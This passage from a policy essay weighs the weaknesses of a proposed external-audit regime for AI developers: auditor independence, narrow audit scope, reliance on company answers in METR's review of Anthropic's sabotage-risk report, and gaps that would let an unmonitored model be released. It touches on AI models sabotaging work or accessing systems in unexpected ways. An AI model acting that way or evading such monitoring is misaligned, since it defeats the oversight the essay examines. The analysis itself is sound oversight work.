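On the first question, the accord looks weaker than the FTC's orders, because the announcements mention no outside approval of the auditor. If each company also pays its auditor, as seems likely, the auditor will have the same reason to be lenient that auditors in Gujarat had before the reform.

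Oddly, companies must hire an auditor a month before their minimum internal standards are due. A strong auditor could use that month to press for demanding standards, but a weaker one will check whatever the company writes, as PwC did at Facebook. The audit may also be narrow. The White House wants the controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor who checked only for this would look for another Hugging Face attack but might not check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

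Access will matter as much as independence. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, and Gomez and colleagues note that METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed assumptions instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence. That may be reasonable when the evidence is dangerous to share, but it means the reviewer has to trust the company's account of the facts. An auditor who saw only OpenAI's written policies before July 2026 could easily have missed that the company's product guardrails weren't protecting its internal tests. Interviews or test logs would have given the auditor a much better chance of finding the gap.

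Suppose an auditor finds, three weeks before a planned release, that a developer isn't monitoring its most capable internal model. The auditor tells the board committee, and the internal team is supposed to check that the company fixes the problem. Under the terms announced so far, the company could still release the model on schedule without telling anyone outside. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

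Existing laws might fill some of the gap. If the developer had put the missing control into its published safety framework, California could sue under SB 53. The European Commission can demand documents, which might include the audit report. The FTC could bring a deception case if the developer publicly claimed to have passed the audit. But someone outside the developer would first have to learn what the auditor had found.
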